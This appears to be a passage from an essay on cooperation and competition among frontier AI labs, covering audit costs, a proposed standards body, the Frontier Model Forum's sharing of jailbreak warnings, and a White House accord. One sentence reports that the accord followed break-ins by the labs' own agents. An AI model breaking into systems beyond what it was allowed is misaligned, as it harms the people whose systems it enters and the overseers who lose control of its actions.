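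The argument predates these bodies. In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and that the discussion about regulation needed to start before the dangers arrived.

Fixed costs are the simplest way a standard could favor large labs. Suppose an audit costs $10 million. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so the audit would cost it about 0.06% of that revenue. A startup that took in $20 million over the same period would spend half its revenue on it.

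The current plans provide some protection against this. If SAFA's first evaluations cover only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, its founders will pay the early costs, and small developers will pay nothing unless their models cross a threshold. But the founders could later lower the threshold or design tests that suit their own products. Giving open-source developers and independent researchers votes on the standards would be a better safeguard than relying on the founders' restraint.

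The labs also answer that they want governments involved. Hassabis proposed a body backed by the American government, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane called for formal federal standards and a regulator. This responds to the complaint that labs shouldn't regulate themselves, which Bill Gates and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg made in September. It is a weaker answer to the charge that the labs are protecting incumbents, because a government can protect incumbents too, and its rules are harder for a small competitor to avoid. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Stocktwits asked about the SAFA plan.

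Some of the opponents have commercial interests at stake. Meta competes with SAFA's founders, and Nvidia could sell fewer chips if safety rules slowed AI development. Zuckerberg has argued that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products and that no public or private body should govern AI. That approach would avoid a barrier to entry, but it would also leave each lab to judge the safety of its own products.

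Small developers don't receive the warnings shared through the Forum, even though attackers may try the same jailbreaks on their models. The leading labs would gain an advantage by keeping useful safety information to themselves, rather than by imposing expensive rules. The Forum has said it wants to develop tools and resources for the wider safety community, which would reduce this advantage if that community includes small developers.

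### What makes cooperation easier

The table compares the main cases. Its judgments about who gains are inferred from what each arrangement provides.

| Case | What labs share | Who gains | Commitment | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum's 2025 agreement | Jailbreaks, threats and some information about dangerous capabilities | Members that receive warnings, and their users | Six members signed, but sharing is voluntary | Membership and the types of information |
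| Action against distillation | Detection methods and reports of violations | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | No known duty to share | Almost nothing |
| Cryptography statement | A public position, with details going to the government | People with vulnerable systems, and the two labs | Public promises by two labs | Part of the move to new encryption |
| Government testing | Models, with the tester only | Each tested lab and its users | Voluntary agreements with each lab | Little beyond the existence of the agreements |
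| SAFA | Planned rules for tests, incidents and auditors | Possibly the public, and possibly the founders | None yet | Nothing yet |
| White House accord | Deadlines now, and standards later | The public, if the audits are thorough | Six signatories, with no legal duty | Public announcements and the hiring of auditors |

A common outside threat seems to help rival labs cooperate, because sharing is easier to justify when it mainly hurts attackers. The Forum's members all face people who try to jailbreak their models, and the three labs that acted against distillation wanted to stop the same kind of copying.

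But labs can cooperate without an outside threat. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models to find faults in their own products. The White House accord followed break-ins by the labs' own agents, so the danger it addresses comes largely from the labs that signed it. An outside threat can also limit cooperation. A group that shares information partly to defend itself against Chinese labs will find it harder to include them, even though an accident at a Chinese lab could hurt everyone.

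Labs also cooperate more readily when they don't have to reveal what their models can do. Learning about a jailbreak or a deadline for hiring an auditor does little to help a competitor build a better product. The exception is the Forum's third category, dangerous capabilities. The Forum says members have shared the information its agreement covers, but its examples are vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and safety protocols, so it is unclear how much members have revealed about their best models.

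The cryptography statement is also a partial exception. Both companies revealed that unreleased models had helped find important weaknesses, which gave competitors some information about those models' abilities. But both had already made similar discoveries, and the government had publicly referred to them, so neither company gave away much of a lead. They also withheld the details that would have helped a rival most.

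Intermediaries appear to make deeper access possible. Labs let government testers examine unreleased models that they don't show to each other, and an intermediary can pass on a warning without revealing everything behind it. Labs also worked together directly in the 2025 tests, but those covered only released models. An intermediary doesn't guarantee deeper access, though. By the end of 2026, the Forum had existed for more than three years with no public sign that it had organized tests between its members.

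These comparisons rest on about half a dozen cases, and several explanations fit them equally well. The Forum's agreement involves outside attackers, limited information about capabilities and an intermediary, so its survival can't show which matters most. Failed attempts at cooperation are also less likely to become public than successful ones.

Government pressure may matter as much as any of these conditions. The White House told three labs to find consensus, hosted the signing of the accord and then set dates with the companies. The labs also consulted the government before issuing their statement on cryptography. Another possible explanation is that the labs gave up little by cooperating, since none of these arrangements is known to have required a lab to delay a product at a competitor's request.

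SpaceXAI's conduct in 2027 could help test these explanations. The company competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, and its owner has sued OpenAI, but it has promised to coordinate with both through the Forum. If it shares serious vulnerabilities with them after the accord's deadlines pass, that would suggest an intermediary can sustain cooperation between hostile rivals without constant government attention.
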